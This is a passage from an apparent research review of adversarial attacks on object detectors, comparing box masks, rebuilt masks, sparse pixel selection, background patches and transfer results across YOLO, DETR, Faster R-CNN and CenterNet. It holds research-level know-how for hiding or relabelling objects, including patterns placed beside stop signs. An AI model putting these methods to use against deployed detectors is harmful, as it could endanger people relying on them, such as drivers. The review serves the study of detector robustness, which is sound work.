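| Targeted, most frequent class | 89.9% | 86.1 | 44.8 |
| Targeted, most confident class | 77.0% | 92.0 | 57.7 |
| Whole image, all objects | 79.8% | 0.3 (all objects) | 23.2 |

The targeted attack on the most confident class failed 2,303 times out of 10,000. In 1,750 of those failures, the detector no longer reported any box that overlapped the mask, so the attack had nothing left to relabel. An attacker who only wanted the object to disappear would have counted these as successes. Excluding these 1,750 cases, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time.

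The mAP column measures how much of the detector's output on the clean image is preserved outside the mask, taking that output as correct. Most of it is preserved, but the losses show that changing pixels inside the mask can affect detections elsewhere, partly by altering which boxes the first stage proposes. The losses were greater for the most frequent class, which has a larger mask, and for targeted attacks, which make larger changes.

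The researchers also passed the altered images to a captioning system that uses Faster R-CNN's features. After the whole-image attack, the old and new captions had no sequence of three words in common. The confined attacks preserved much more of the caption, although they often changed how it described the attacked object. When the original caption named that object, the confined attacks removed its name in 54% to 80% of cases. In one example, relabelling a sheep as a cat produced a caption about a cat lying in the grass. In another, the attack relabelled birds as a sign, and the new caption mentioned a skateboard.

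The comparison with the whole-image attack is weak evidence about the mask's effect. The whole-image attack can change more pixels, but it also has a different goal and more steps. It pushes every box towards one fixed label until none of the original objects remains, and it may take 120 steps. An attack that relabels everything in a photograph should change the caption more, whichever pixels it uses.

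### A mask rebuilt at every step

Phuc, Vuong and colleagues take another approach in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, which they released in December 2024 and published in 2025. Their attack runs the detector again at each step and builds a new mask from the boxes it reports on the current image:

x_(i+1) = x_i + λ · ∇L(x_i) ⊙ M(x_i)

Here λ is the step size and M(x_i) is the sum of the current boxes, each represented by an array with ones inside the box and zeros elsewhere. L is the detector's training loss, which combines errors in box position, in confidence that an object is present, and in class. The attack increases this loss. Each change is proportional to the gradient, as in DAG.

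The attack ends when the detector reports no boxes or when it reaches the maximum number of steps. The attacker can also set either of two further stopping rules:

- Stop when distortion reaches a chosen level. Distortion here is 1 minus the normalised cross-correlation, which measures how closely the pixel values of two images rise and fall together.
- Stop when the attack reaches a chosen success rate.

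Under either rule, the attack never goes back to shrink a perturbation that already works, so the result depends on the path it took.

Phuc and colleagues tested the attack on COCO with a confidence threshold of 0.50. It cut the mAP of YOLOv8n, the smallest of five versions of the YOLOv8 detector, from 25.04 to 0.06. The mAP of the seven other detectors fell to between 0.02 and 0.30 when the attack had access to their gradients.

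Perturbations built on YOLOv8x, the largest version, transferred well. They lowered YOLOv8n's score to 1.42, Faster R-CNN's from 27.90 to 5.32, and that of a detector based on the Swin Transformer from 32.47 to 8.57. Perturbations built on YOLOv8n transferred much less well to YOLOv8x, lowering its score only from 40.02 to 29.52.

The researchers suggest that larger detectors yield more general perturbations. The size of the perturbations is another possible explanation, because the attack distorts images more when it targets larger detectors. For one photograph of a bear, the cross-correlation with the original was 0.9996 after the attack on YOLOv8n and 0.9436 after the one on YOLOv8x. Separating the two effects would require a test at equal distortion.

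The confidence threshold determines which objects the detector reports and therefore which ones the mask covers. With a threshold of 0.50, an object whose score falls to 0.45 drops out of both the output and the mask, so the attack stops pushing its score lower. In one example, after 90 steps, the detector reported nothing at a threshold of 0.50 but still reported objects, though inaccurately, at 0.25. An attacker who doesn't know the user's threshold would do better to build the mask with a low one.

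### Boxes that move, vanish, overlap or fill the image

A detector's boxes often shift as the image changes. With a fixed mask, a box can move partly outside the region where the attack may change pixels. A rebuilt mask follows the box, but the changes made at earlier positions remain. If a 100 × 100 box moves right by 10 pixels four times during an attack, the fixed mask covers 10,000 pixels, while the rebuilt masks together cover 14,000. A rebuilt mask can also spread to the background if the detector reports an object there. In the 90-step example, the detector reported wrong objects before it reported none, although their boxes may not have been on the background.

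When the detector no longer finds an object, a rebuilt mask excludes that object's pixels unless another box also covers them. This avoids further changes to an object the attack has hidden. If changes elsewhere make the object detectable again, its box returns to the mask. A fixed mask keeps all its pixels available, so Pick-Object-Attack can change the pixels of a sheep that has lost its label to attack those still labeled as sheep.

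*Fast Local Attack* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier mask that is rebuilt during the attack. It was designed for CenterNet, a detector that finds objects by their centre points, and consists of a square around each point that the attack hasn't yet defeated. At first, the detector still found some objects after all their centre points had been defeated, because the attack had raised the scores of neighbouring points, which produced almost identical boxes. Liao and colleagues solved this by attacking the neighbouring points from the start.

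They also varied the size of the squares. Success on COCO rose until the size setting reached 16, then levelled off or fell slightly, while the time per attack kept falling until the setting reached about 48. Larger squares also changed more pixels. In their main tests the attack changed 30% to 38% of the image, but the perturbation's L2 size was about twice what they measured for DAG on a different detector.

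Overlapping boxes are a problem for any mask. In one image tested by Phuc and colleagues, the box around an orange lies inside the box around a person. Their attack needed about 580 steps to remove every detection, compared with 90 for an image with separate boxes. Other differences between the two photographs could account for part of the gap, but Phuc and colleagues describe overlap as a general weakness of their method, which then needs more steps and more distortion.

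A likely reason is that the orange's box lies entirely inside the person's, so no mask can give the two objects separate pixels, and a change that lowers the orange's score may raise the person's. LIP's cropping wouldn't remove this conflict either, because the regions for the two objects would overlap. If an implementation follows the formula for the rebuilt mask literally and adds the boxes, a pixel in two boxes also has a mask value of 2 and changes twice as much at each step. Pick-Object-Attack's mask contains only zeros and ones, so a pixel in several boxes counts once.

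Overlap also makes it harder for Pick-Object-Attack to avoid affecting other objects. If it targets the orange, it has to change pixels that belong to the person. The high mAP values in the table cover only detections outside the mask, so they don't show how the attack would affect detection of the person.

A mask hardly restricts the attack if an object fills the image. If a box covers 80% of the image, changing every pixel in the box by the same amount gives a perturbation with √0.8, or about 89%, of the L2 length it would have over the whole image. In a crowded scene, many smaller boxes can together cover just as much. A rebuilt mask may shrink as detections disappear, but by then the attack has changed most of the image. Pick-Object-Attack covers less of a crowded scene if the chosen class has only a few boxes.

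### The same attack with and without a mask

Neither Mohamad Nezami and colleagues nor Phuc and colleagues report running their attack without the mask while keeping everything else unchanged. The distortion-aware paper compares its results with those of DAG, but on different detectors. The two papers show that confined attacks can succeed, but not whether the mask helped or hurt, or whether the same attack over the whole image would have found a smaller perturbation.

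They also don't show how much the mask protected other objects. Pick-Object-Attack's loss covers only the boxes of one class, so even without a mask, changing the labels of other objects would do little to improve the loss. To measure the mask's contribution, a researcher would have to keep the loss, step size and stopping rule, set M to 1 everywhere, and compare the results.

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares attacks with and without a mask that excludes the background. The target was Oriented R-CNN, a two-stage detector that draws rotated boxes, tested on the aerial photographs of the DOTA benchmark. Its mAP on clean images was 83.3, counting a box as correct at an IoU of at least 0.5. Projected gradient descent lowered this to 10.0 without the mask, but only to 54.4 with it. The paper's own attack, LGP, lowered it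 to 4.0 without the mask and 19.0 with it.

Masking therefore weakened these attacks, whereas cropping had greatly strengthened the attack on faces. The size of the allowed region may explain part of the difference. LIP's squares extend well beyond small faces, while a foreground mask on an aerial photograph can leave very few pixels to change around a small vehicle. The mask also excludes surroundings that may influence the detection. *Out-of-the-box* gives an example where changing pixels outside a cake's box was enough to remove the cake from the detections. Interference between objects probably matters less in Li and colleagues' tests, since DOTA images are often crowded and the unmasked attacks still worked well.

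LGP normally uses a penalty instead of a hard mask. The attack minimises a total that includes the size of the changes, and it gives each pixel a weight in that total. For a pixel at distance d from the centre of an object's box, with width w and height h, the weight is proportional to

d / √(w² + h²)

The penalty for changing pixels is reduced within a region 1.5 times as wide and as high as the object's box. Its relative weight is 0 at the centre of the box, 0.5 at the box's corners, and 1 everywhere outside the region. The attack can still change the background where this helps enough to outweigh the penalty. Once the attack has hidden an object, the full penalty applies to that object's pixels too, which discourages further changes there.

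LGP can therefore change any pixel in the image, although it concentrates its changes on objects. In tests, the version with the penalty reduced Oriented R-CNN's mAP to 4.0.

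## Do the pixels that decide a detection lie inside its box?

A bounding box shows where a detector places an object, but pixels outside the box may also affect the detection. In a convolutional detector, most of the pixels that matter for a confident detection are inside the box. The surroundings matter more when the object is small or the detector is unsure of it, and in attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there. In many transformer detectors, any part of the image can affect any box.

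### How distant pixels affect a detection

In a convolutional network, each value in a layer is a weighted sum of a small window of values in the previous layer, often 3 × 3. A value's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three layers of 3 × 3 windows, which produce a receptive field of 7 × 7 pixels. Each further layer widens the field, and layers that skip positions widen it faster. In a deep detector, the field can cover the whole image.

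A pixel near the edge of the field has much less influence than one at the centre, because fewer paths lead from it to the output. Along one row of the 7 × 7 field, the positions have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the centre pixel has 49 paths and each corner pixel has one, which gives the centre 49 times as much influence as a corner if all the weights are equal.

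Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that in simplified networks with many layers, this influence approaches a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows linearly, so deeper networks use a smaller share of their receptive fields. The part they use is the effective receptive field, which LIP's squares around faces approximate. In one trained network for labelling street scenes, the full field was 505 × 505 pixels, but the effective field was only about 150 pixels across, or about 7% of the area.

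A field of that width extends well beyond the box of a small object but fits inside the box of a large one. Suppose that pixels' influence on a score follows a bell curve around the centre of a square box, with a standard deviation of 37.5 pixels, so that 150 pixels span two standard deviations on each side. The linear formulas for the least perturbation then give the cost of staying inside the box:

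| Side of the box | Influence from outside | Rise in least L2 | Rise in least L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pixels | 67% | 35% | 200% |
| 150 pixels | 9% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 300 pixels | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Real gradients are much less regular than this calculation assumes, and a detector's candidates aren't all centred on the box. But the calculation suggests that including a margin around the box helps a lot for a small object and almost not at all for a large one, especially if the attacker wants a low L-infinity norm.

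Transformer detectors can connect distant parts of an image in a single layer. In self-attention, the new feature at each position is a weighted average of features from all positions. Suppose a patch of sky has a weight of 0.02 in the average for a position on a dog. If the weights stay fixed, a change of 5 in the sky's feature shifts the dog's new feature by 0.1, however far apart they are. The change can also alter the weights, because the network computes them from the features.

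Carion and colleagues think this global processing is probably why DETR does better than Faster R-CNN on large objects. Other transformer detectors attend to less of the image. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020), for example, limits attention to a few sampling points around a reference position. YOLOv11 also has attention modules, which *VajraV1* (2025) describes, so comparing it with a transformer detector doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

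### Hiding objects with a patch in the corner

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested whether an attacker can hide objects from a detector without changing the objects' pixels. They placed a 100 × 100 pixel patch near the top-left corner of 416 × 416 images from PASCAL VOC and used only images in which the patch didn't overlap any object of the target class.

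A patch optimised for each image lowered the mAP of YOLOv2 from 76.0 to 55.4. White patches and random noise had almost no effect. The researchers ignored false detections at the patch itself, so the attack couldn't lower the score by making the detector report objects there. Average precision fell by about 35 points for trains but only 5 for dining tables.

They then shrank the receptive field by using 1 × 1 windows in the detector's later layers. They used one patch for all images of a class, and it lowered the ordinary detector's mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. The modified detector had an mAP of 59.55 without a patch and 59.57 with one. This is good evidence that the patch works through the receptive field.

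The modified detector was immune to the patch, but on clean images it scored only about three points more than the ordinary detector did under attack. Its smaller windows also reduce what the network can learn, so the low score doesn't reflect only the loss of context. A gentler change suggests the detector doesn't need much of the outside influence. Saha and colleagues trained YOLOv2 with a penalty on influence from outside each box, which left its clean mAP at 76.09 and raised its mAP under attack to 64.84.

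The patch could take any colours, so this attack is far from minimal. It shows that distant pixels can hide an object, but gives little evidence of how small the change could be.

### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

Another way to find the pixels behind a detection is to hide parts of the image and see whether the detection remains. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler use this approach to guide a black-box attack called BlackCAtt. They look for a minimal sufficient pixel set, a smallest set of pixels that still produces the detection when a neutral masking value replaces all the others.

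Their tool, ReX, needs only the detector's outputs. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Hide different parts of the image and run the detector on each version.
2. Rank the pixels by how far the detection depends on them.
3. Start from a fully masked image and restore pixels in order of rank until the detection returns.

The restored pixels form the set, which is sufficient for the detection but may not be necessary. If a dog's head and its hindquarters would each produce the detection alone, the image has two sufficient sets, and the detector may still find the dog from its hindquarters after an attacker alters the head. ReX finds only one set per detection, which Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest may be one reason their attacks sometimes fail.

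They computed these sets for COCO images in which the detector reported exactly one object. On YOLOv11, 62.45% of 5,437 sets were at least partly outside the box. The share was 63.29% for RT-DETR, a real-time transformer detector, and 74.58% for Faster R-CNN, although the breakdown for Faster R-CNN adds up to more than 100%.

These figures make the surroundings seem more important than they are, because a set counts as "not fully inside" if even one pixel lies outside. Fewer than 1% of YOLOv11's sets were wholly outside the box. The average share of a set's pixels inside the box rose from 53% for the least confident detections to 94% for the most confident. For RT-DETR, about 7% of sets were wholly outside, and the average share inside was only 85% even for the most confident detections.

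Navaratnarajah and colleagues also measured the overlap between set and box with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The coefficient fell slightly as confidence rose, which they take as a sign that context still matters for confident detections. But it is also low when a small set lies inside a large box. At YOLOv11's highest confidence, it averaged 0.28. If that and the 94% held for a single image, the set would be only about 18% as large as the box, and the low overlap would come mainly from pixels in the box but outside the set.

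The method is also limited because a mostly masked image looks very different from the photographs used to train the detector. Pixels that are enough to produce a detection in the masked image may not be the ones that matter most in the full photograph, and testing whether they are requires changing them in that photograph. A different masking value might also give a different set of pixels.

### Changing the set inside and outside the box

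Navaratnarajah and colleagues did this with four simple changes: blurring the pixels, adding noise, shifting them slightly, or adding a constant to their values. They applied each change once, to either the part of the set inside the box or the part outside, and ran the detector once on the result.

On YOLOv11, changes inside the box removed 7.8% of detections, and changes outside it removed 3.3%. Successful changes outside the box covered fewer pixels on average (about 948, compared with 3,001 inside) and had lower L2 and LPIPS values.

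The smaller area doesn't show that pixels outside the box are more effective. The outside part of a set is usually much smaller, so there were fewer pixels to change. The averages also include only the successes, which may have involved different images. A fairer test would change the same number of pixels inside and outside the box in the same image.

Removal was much rarer on RT-DETR, at 0.10% inside the box and 0.07% outside. The paper gives average areas of 163 and 38 pixels for these changes, but those areas match its detailed results for Faster R-CNN. Its detailed results for RT-DETR give averages of about 4 pixels inside and 17 outside, so the claim that outside changes are smaller doesn't hold for RT-DETR. Removal is very rare in both sets of results.

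The detailed results also show how much the goal matters. The table totals the successes from all four changes, so one image can count up to four times.

| Detector and region changed | Object removed | Object relabelled | New object added |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, inside | 2,946 | 1,545 | 2,856 |
| YOLOv11, outside | 1,252 | 589 | 2,708 |
| RT-DETR, inside | 59 | 325 | 1,454 |
| RT-DETR, outside | 38 | 158 | 1,113 |

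On YOLOv11, changes inside the box were more than twice as successful at removing or relabelling the object, but they had hardly any advantage for adding a new one. This makes sense because a new object needs only one candidate, which can be anywhere in the image, inside or outside the existing object's box.

How easily a detection can be removed also depends on its confidence. The cake that disappeared after changes outside its box had a confidence of only 0.273, so a small drop was probably enough to remove it, whereas a detection at 0.95 would have to drop much further.

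None of these changes were optimised, so the low rates don't show how well a determined attacker could do from outside the box. BlackCAtt searches for better changes to the pixels in the set, and the same researchers also restricted standard black-box attacks to those pixels.

### The Butterfly Effect attack

Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, searched for faint changes in one part of an image that disturb detections in another. Their black-box attack has three objectives:

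- **A small perturbation.** The attack minimises the L2 length.
- **Damage to the detections.** For each original box, the attack finds the new box of the same class that overlaps it most, and records their IoU, or 0 if there is no such box. The average is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if every original object disappears or gets a new label.
- **Distance from the objects.** A change scores higher the further it lies from the nearest box centre, and changes inside or close to a box lower the score.

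These objectives conflict because changes close to an object usually damage its detection more easily. Doan and colleagues therefore used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that collects a range of compromises instead of a single best answer. It starts with 100 random perturbations and one that changes nothing. Over 100 rounds, it creates new perturbations by swapping pixel values between existing ones and randomly altering up to 1% of the pixels.

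To choose which perturbations to keep, the algorithm compares them on all three objectives. A perturbation gets the top rank if no other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, if two perturbations are equally far from the objects, one with length 10 and a damage score of 0.6 and another with length 20 and a score of 0.3 can both have the top rank. If two perturbations have the same rank, the algorithm gives priority to the one with fewer others similar to it.

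The researchers trained 25 copies each of YOLOv5 and DETR from different random seeds, and tested each copy on 16 images from KITTI, a set of driving scenes. They added noise only to the right half of each image and looked for changes to detections in the left half. DETR's detections degraded more than YOLOv5's, and with less noise. In one scene, visible noise had no noticeable effect on YOLOv5's detections on the left, while very weak noise shrank DETR's box around a car there.

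YOLOv5 was vulnerable too. In an example with the halves reversed, slight noise on the left half of the image made it miss bicycles on the right. Other perturbations made it detect a person who wasn't there, and some even corrected existing errors.

The greater effect on DETR is what one would expect from self-attention. But 16 images per model is a small sample, and Doan and colleagues plot the trade-offs between the objectives without giving success rates. They also define the damage score over every box in the image, including boxes in the half with the noise, so a low score doesn't establish that the damage occurred at a distance, though the example images do show such cases.

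The single-step changes rarely removed RT-DETR's detections, which seems to conflict with these results, but the tests were very different. The genetic search could try thousands of perturbations over half the image, while the single-step method changed only a small set of pixels once. Doan and colleagues also counted a shrunken box as damage. RT-DETR's detections were also harder to remove because 2,269 of the 2,717 were in the highest confidence range.

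### Faint patches and visible triggers in the background

White-box attacks can exploit the background more effectively. Li, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, started with small background patches that were at least a fifth of the largest box's longer side away from any object. They extended the patches where the gradient was strongest and added faint changes inside them. Across 13 detectors tested on COCO, mAP fell by about 40%. For one version of Faster R-CNN it fell from 66.0 to 36.2, while equally strong random noise in the patches left it at 65.8.

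Part of the fall in mAP came from false detections. On an SSD detector, an attack designed only to raise false detections lowered mAP from 48.3 to 26.2, while one designed only to weaken the correct classes lowered it to 36.9. The fall therefore doesn't show how many real objects disappeared. The patches also barely transferred between one-stage and two-stage detectors.

A visible pattern placed outside an object's box can often hide the object from a detector. In *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) designed patterns to go beside stop signs. With the best patterns, YOLOv3 missed the sign in 66.6% of 500 test images, and YOLOv5 missed it in 58.6%. The main difficulty is that the sign itself remains intact, so the attack pushes the detector's internal features towards those it computes when a grey rectangle covers the sign. Such a pattern is not designed to be small,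 but it can work on many images without altering the object.

### Where the box is a good boundary

Staying inside the box lowers an attack's success more for some goals than for others. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, found that confining changes to the target's box on PASCAL VOC cut success from 98.57% to 88.63% for hiding objects, from 88.63% to 66.74% for relabelling them and from 68.20% to 34.54% for inventing them. Their attack had a second aim besides fooling the detector, so the drops may be smaller for an attacker who only wants to fool it.

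To hide a large, confidently detected object from a convolutional detector, an attacker can reasonably change only the pixels inside its box. Most of the influence on the score probably comes from those pixels, so the attacker loses little by leaving the background alone. For a small object, including a margin around the box should help, as it did for faces. A margin may also help with a low-confidence detection, because more of its sufficient pixels tend to lie outside the box.

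The evidence is less clear for relabelling. Yin and colleagues measured a large drop, but in the single-step tests on YOLOv11, changes inside the box had about the same advantage for relabelling as for removal. The second aim of Yin and colleagues' attack might explain some of the difference.

To make a detector report an object that isn't there, the attacker should allow changes around the place where that object is to appear, and perhaps further away, rather than only inside an existing object's box.

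Limiting an attack to pixels inside the box is harder to justify for transformer detectors. DETR's attention spans the whole image, and Doan and colleagues found that weak noise far from an object could disturb its detection. An attack inside the box can still succeed, but it may need a larger perturbation. The increase may be smaller for Deformable DETR, whose attention samples only a few points around a reference position.

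## How do attacks select individual pixels or small regions?

An attacker can get a box mask directly from the detector's output, but finding the few hundred pixels that matter most is much harder. There are about 4 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose ten pixels from a 640 × 640 image, so no attack can try them all. Attacks instead rank pixels by estimated influence, relax the problem into an easier one, or prune a perturbation that already works.

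### Why choosing pixels is hard

Attacks can't use gradient steps to search directly for the smallest set of pixels, because the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient. If a pixel's change shrinks from 10 intensity levels to 9, the count stays the same. The count falls only when the pixel returns exactly to its original value.

Sorting the pixels by gradient gives the smallest set when there is a single linear score and a cap on each pixel's change. But a detector usually has several candidates for each object, and sorting can fail in that case. Suppose two candidates cover a dog, and the score of each must fall by 0.09. Changing pixel A lowers the first candidate's score by 0.1 and doesn't affect the second, changing pixel B does the opposite, and changing pixel C lowers both by 0.09. Changing C alone is enough, but a ranking by either candidate's gradient puts another pixel ahead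 of it. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, describe the general problem as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve large cases in a reasonable time.

Gradients can also rank pixels badly, because they describe the effect of tiny changes, while a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests this on image classifiers by comparing, partway through a search, the benefit predicted from the gradient for changing each further pixel with the true benefit. On five classifiers for everyday photographs, the rank correlation was only 0.06 to 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. On two of them, the 0.1% of pixels with the highest predicted benefit hindered the attack on average.

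The gradient was much better at ranking pixels that the attack had already changed. On the same classifiers, the predicted and actual effects of restoring such a pixel had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.65. If detectors behave similarly, an attack can choose which pixels to restore more reliably than which new ones to change.

Some black-box attacks work entirely by pruning. They start from an image that already fools the model and restore pixels to their original values as long as the image still fools it. *RLGPA* (2026) notes that the best order, and the best number of pixels to restore at once, can change during the attack, so it uses reinforcement learning to adjust that number as it goes.

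### Three perturbations from one gradient map

In this example, one detection score for a 4 × 4 pixel grey image must fall by 0.09. The second column of the table gives the gradient, measured as how many thousandths the score falls for each intensity level of change. The other columns give three perturbations in whole levels, each of which lowers the score by exactly 0.09 under a linear model.

| | Gradient | Top four pixels | Best 2 × 2 block | Attention weights |
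|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9, 1, 0, 2 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 1, 6, 5, 1 | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 4, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Row 4 | 8, 1, 2, 7 | 3, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 2 |
| Pixels changed | | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| L2 | | 6 | 10 | 5.4 |
| L-infinity | | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The top four pixels have gradients of 9, 8, 7 and 6, which add up to 30, so changing each by 3 levels gives the required 90 thousandths. These pixels lie in three corners and near the middle. The gradients in the best block add up to only 18, so each of its pixels must change by 5 levels, but the perturbation stays in one place.

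Each pixel's attention weight is its gradient divided by the largest gradient, 9. Multiplying one common change by these weights gives changes of 0.3 to 2.8 levels at 14 pixels. Rounding to whole levels removes the five weakest changes and leaves the total at 90.

An attacker who keeps only the largest changes from the weighted perturbation would have to enlarge them to make up for the pixels left out. The changes at the top four pixels are 3, 2, 2 and 2 levels, which together lower the score by only 0.069, too little for the attack to work.

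### SparseFool's approximation of the boundary

SparseFool, an attack on classifiers, minimises L1, the sum of the absolute changes, instead of the number of changed pixels. If the boundary between two labels is flat, the smallest L1 change that crosses it puts as much of the change as possible into the value with the strongest effect. Minimising L1 therefore tends to produce few changes.

Modas and colleagues first run DeepFool, which finds a nearby image just across the boundary, usually by changing almost every pixel slightly. The gradient at that image gives the direction of a flat approximation to the boundary. A linear solver then looks for a sparse route to it from the original image:

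1. Choose the unused colour value with the largest gradient.
2. Change it by exactly the amount needed to reach the flat boundary.
3. If that takes it past black or white, clip it to the valid range.
4. If the image is still short of the boundary, repeat with the next value.

On the toy map, the solver starts with the pixel whose gradient is 9 and computes a change of 90/9 = 10 levels. If that pixel is only 4 levels from white, clipping limits the change to 4 levels, which produces a fall of only 36 of the required 90 thousandths. The solver then changes the pixel with a gradient of 8 by 54/8 = 6.75 levels to produce the remaining 54.

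Real decision boundaries are curved, so the changed image may not fool the network. If it doesn't, SparseFool runs DeepFool again from that image and repeats the process. The attacker can also aim somewhat beyond the estimated boundary, which takes fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

Clipping pixel values to the valid range inside the solver is essential. An L1 version of DeepFool that didn't do this fooled one network on almost every image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values were out of range. Clipping them afterwards cut the success rate to 13%.

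### From class labels to object centres

*Category-wise Attack* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adapts SparseFool to CenterNet, a detector that produces a heat map for each class. Each heat map is a coarse grid of scores whose peaks mark the centres of objects. The attack must choose which heat-map points to suppress and which image pixels to change. The paper calls the heat-map points "target pixels", but the changed image pixels can be at other positions.

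As with Fast Local Attack, suppressing only the original peaks isn't enough, because neighbouring points can become peaks instead. New peaks can also appear at the centres of a person's upper and lower halves, both still labelled "person". The points that become new peaks usually start just below the detector's threshold. CenterNet's threshold is 0.3, so the attack targets every point scoring above 0.1.

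The method, Sparse Category-wise Attack (SCA), then works as follows:

1. Choose the class whose target points have the highest total score.
2. Run a version of DeepFool against all of that class's points at once.
3. Approximate the boundary at the resulting image and run SparseFool's linear solver.
4. Run the detector again and drop the points that have changed class or fallen below 0.1.
5. Repeat until no target points remain, or until the attack reaches its iteration limit.

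The solver picks pixels again in each round, and earlier changes stay in the image. SCA therefore doesn't check whether the first changes are still needed, and pruning might help with this.

*Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) extended this work and tested SCA on CenterNet with two backbones, the small ResNet-18 and the more accurate DLA-34. On COCO, SCA cut mAP from 28 to 2.7 with ResNet-18 and from 37 to 3.0 with DLA-34. It changed an average of 0.4% and 0.7% of pixels, respectively, but took 50 and 216 seconds per image.

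The 2020 paper's pixel counts need some caution because it reports averages between 0.22% and 0.65%, but the shares for its 18 example images range from 2.0% to 11.7%. Either the examples are not typical or the two sets of figures measure different things. At 512 × 512 pixels, the averages correspond to roughly 600 to 1,700 changed pixels, and the examples to 5,000 to 31,000.

The number of pixels changed also depends on how much each pixel's colour may change. In tests on 100 COCO images, Liao and colleagues found that a looser limit on each colour change let SCA finish sooner and change fewer pixels. Limits below 5% of the colour range made the attack less successful.

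### Squares and semantic regions

Fast Local Attack, by Liao and colleagues, also targets CenterNet, using a mask of squares around the points where the attack hasn't yet succeeded. In each step, it computes the gradient of the loss for each class and divides each gradient by its largest entry, so that no class dominates. It then adds up the gradients, takes the sign of the sum and applies the mask. On COCO, the attack cut the mAP of CenterNet with a DLA-34 backbone from 38 to 0.8, taking 4.7 seconds per image and changing 36% of the pixels.

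Square regions fit objects poorly. In an example from Xie, Hu and colleagues, squares 50 pixels wide miss the faces of a person and a dog, while squares 120 pixels wide include a lot of background. They instead use a semantic mask, which follows the regions the network responds to. They compute how strongly the target scores depend on each position in four layers of the network, scale the results to between 0 and 1, and enlarge them to the size of the image. The mask includes only pixels whose values exceed 0.5 in all four layers.

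The 2023 paper applies the same sign-step attack to the whole image, to squares and to the semantic mask, so it isolates the effect of the region much better than most comparisons do. The table gives results for the DLA-34 backbone on PASCAL VOC, which had a clean mAP of 79, with SCA for comparison. The last column shows how the altered images affected Faster R-CNN, which had a clean mAP of 71.

| Region | Pixels changed | mAP under attack | Time per image | Faster R-CNN mAP |
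|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99% | 5 | 1.2 s | 53 |
| Squares | 32% | 8 | 3.1 s | 51 |
| Semantic mask | 28% | 6 | 4.0 s | 57 |
| SCA | 0.3% | 11 | 117.3 s | 44 |

When the sign-step attack left about 70% of the image unchanged, it lowered mAP by only one to three points less than when it could change every pixel. Restricting the attack saved no time, because it still has to compute gradients through the whole network and may need more steps when it can change fewer pixels. Fast Local Attack is about ten times faster than DAG, but the table suggests that its mask isn't the reason. A more likely reason is that it attacks all objects at once and needs 10 to 50 steps, compared with 150 to 200 for DAG.

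The semantic mask used fewer pixels than the squares and did more damage to CenterNet, but it transferred less well to Faster R-CNN. Since the mask is based on one network's internal responses, it may leave out pixels that matter more to another network.

### Transfer after JPEG compression

SCA transferred best of the four attacks, even though its perturbation was the sparsest and so might seem the most closely fitted to one detector. The researchers suggest that attacking every object in a class at once helps transfer because it keeps the perturbation from overfitting to one object. But the sign-step attacks also do this, so it can't explain why SCA transferred better than them.

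The researchers saved each altered image as a JPEG before testing whether the attack transferred to the other detectors, which may explain part of the difference. JPEG compresses an image in small blocks, so a change to one pixel can spread to its neighbours. The images given to Faster R-CNN therefore probably differed from the originals at far more than 0.3% of pixels.

Saving the images as JPEGs also weakened SCA considerably on the detector it was built for. Liao and colleagues report that CenterNet with DLA-34 scored 11 on the unsaved SCA images and 41 on the saved ones. Faster R-CNN scored 44 on the saved images, so they were about as harmful to it as to their intended target. For the whole-image attack, CenterNet's score rose only from 5 to 7. They also found that saving weakened DAG even more, raising Faster R-CNN's score from 5 to 60.

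The source network also affects how well the attack transfers to other detectors. On COCO, SCA images built with DLA-34 cut the mAP of CornerNet, which finds objects by their corners, from 43 to 12, while those built with ResNet-18 cut it only to 35. The researchers point out that DLA-34's heat map is more concentrated on the objects, which may make its perturbations less specific to one network.

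### Focusing on the strongest outputs

Cilloni, Walter and Fleming (2022), in *Focused Adversarial Attacks*, filter the detector's outputs instead of the image's pixels. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, produces about 8 million class scores for an image. In one example, 99.98% of them were at or below 0.05, which leaves about 1,600 that were higher. The attack ignores every score below a threshold t and lowers the sum of the rest:

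focused activation = Σ max(0, s − t)

Here s runs over all the class scores. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of this sum with respect to the image and changes the pixels by its sign. It also updates the set of active scores, since scores that fall below t drop out. If t is too high, the set can be empty from the start, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. This often happened on SSD300 at t = 0.5, so the researchers lowered t to 0.1 for their tests on PASCAL VOC.

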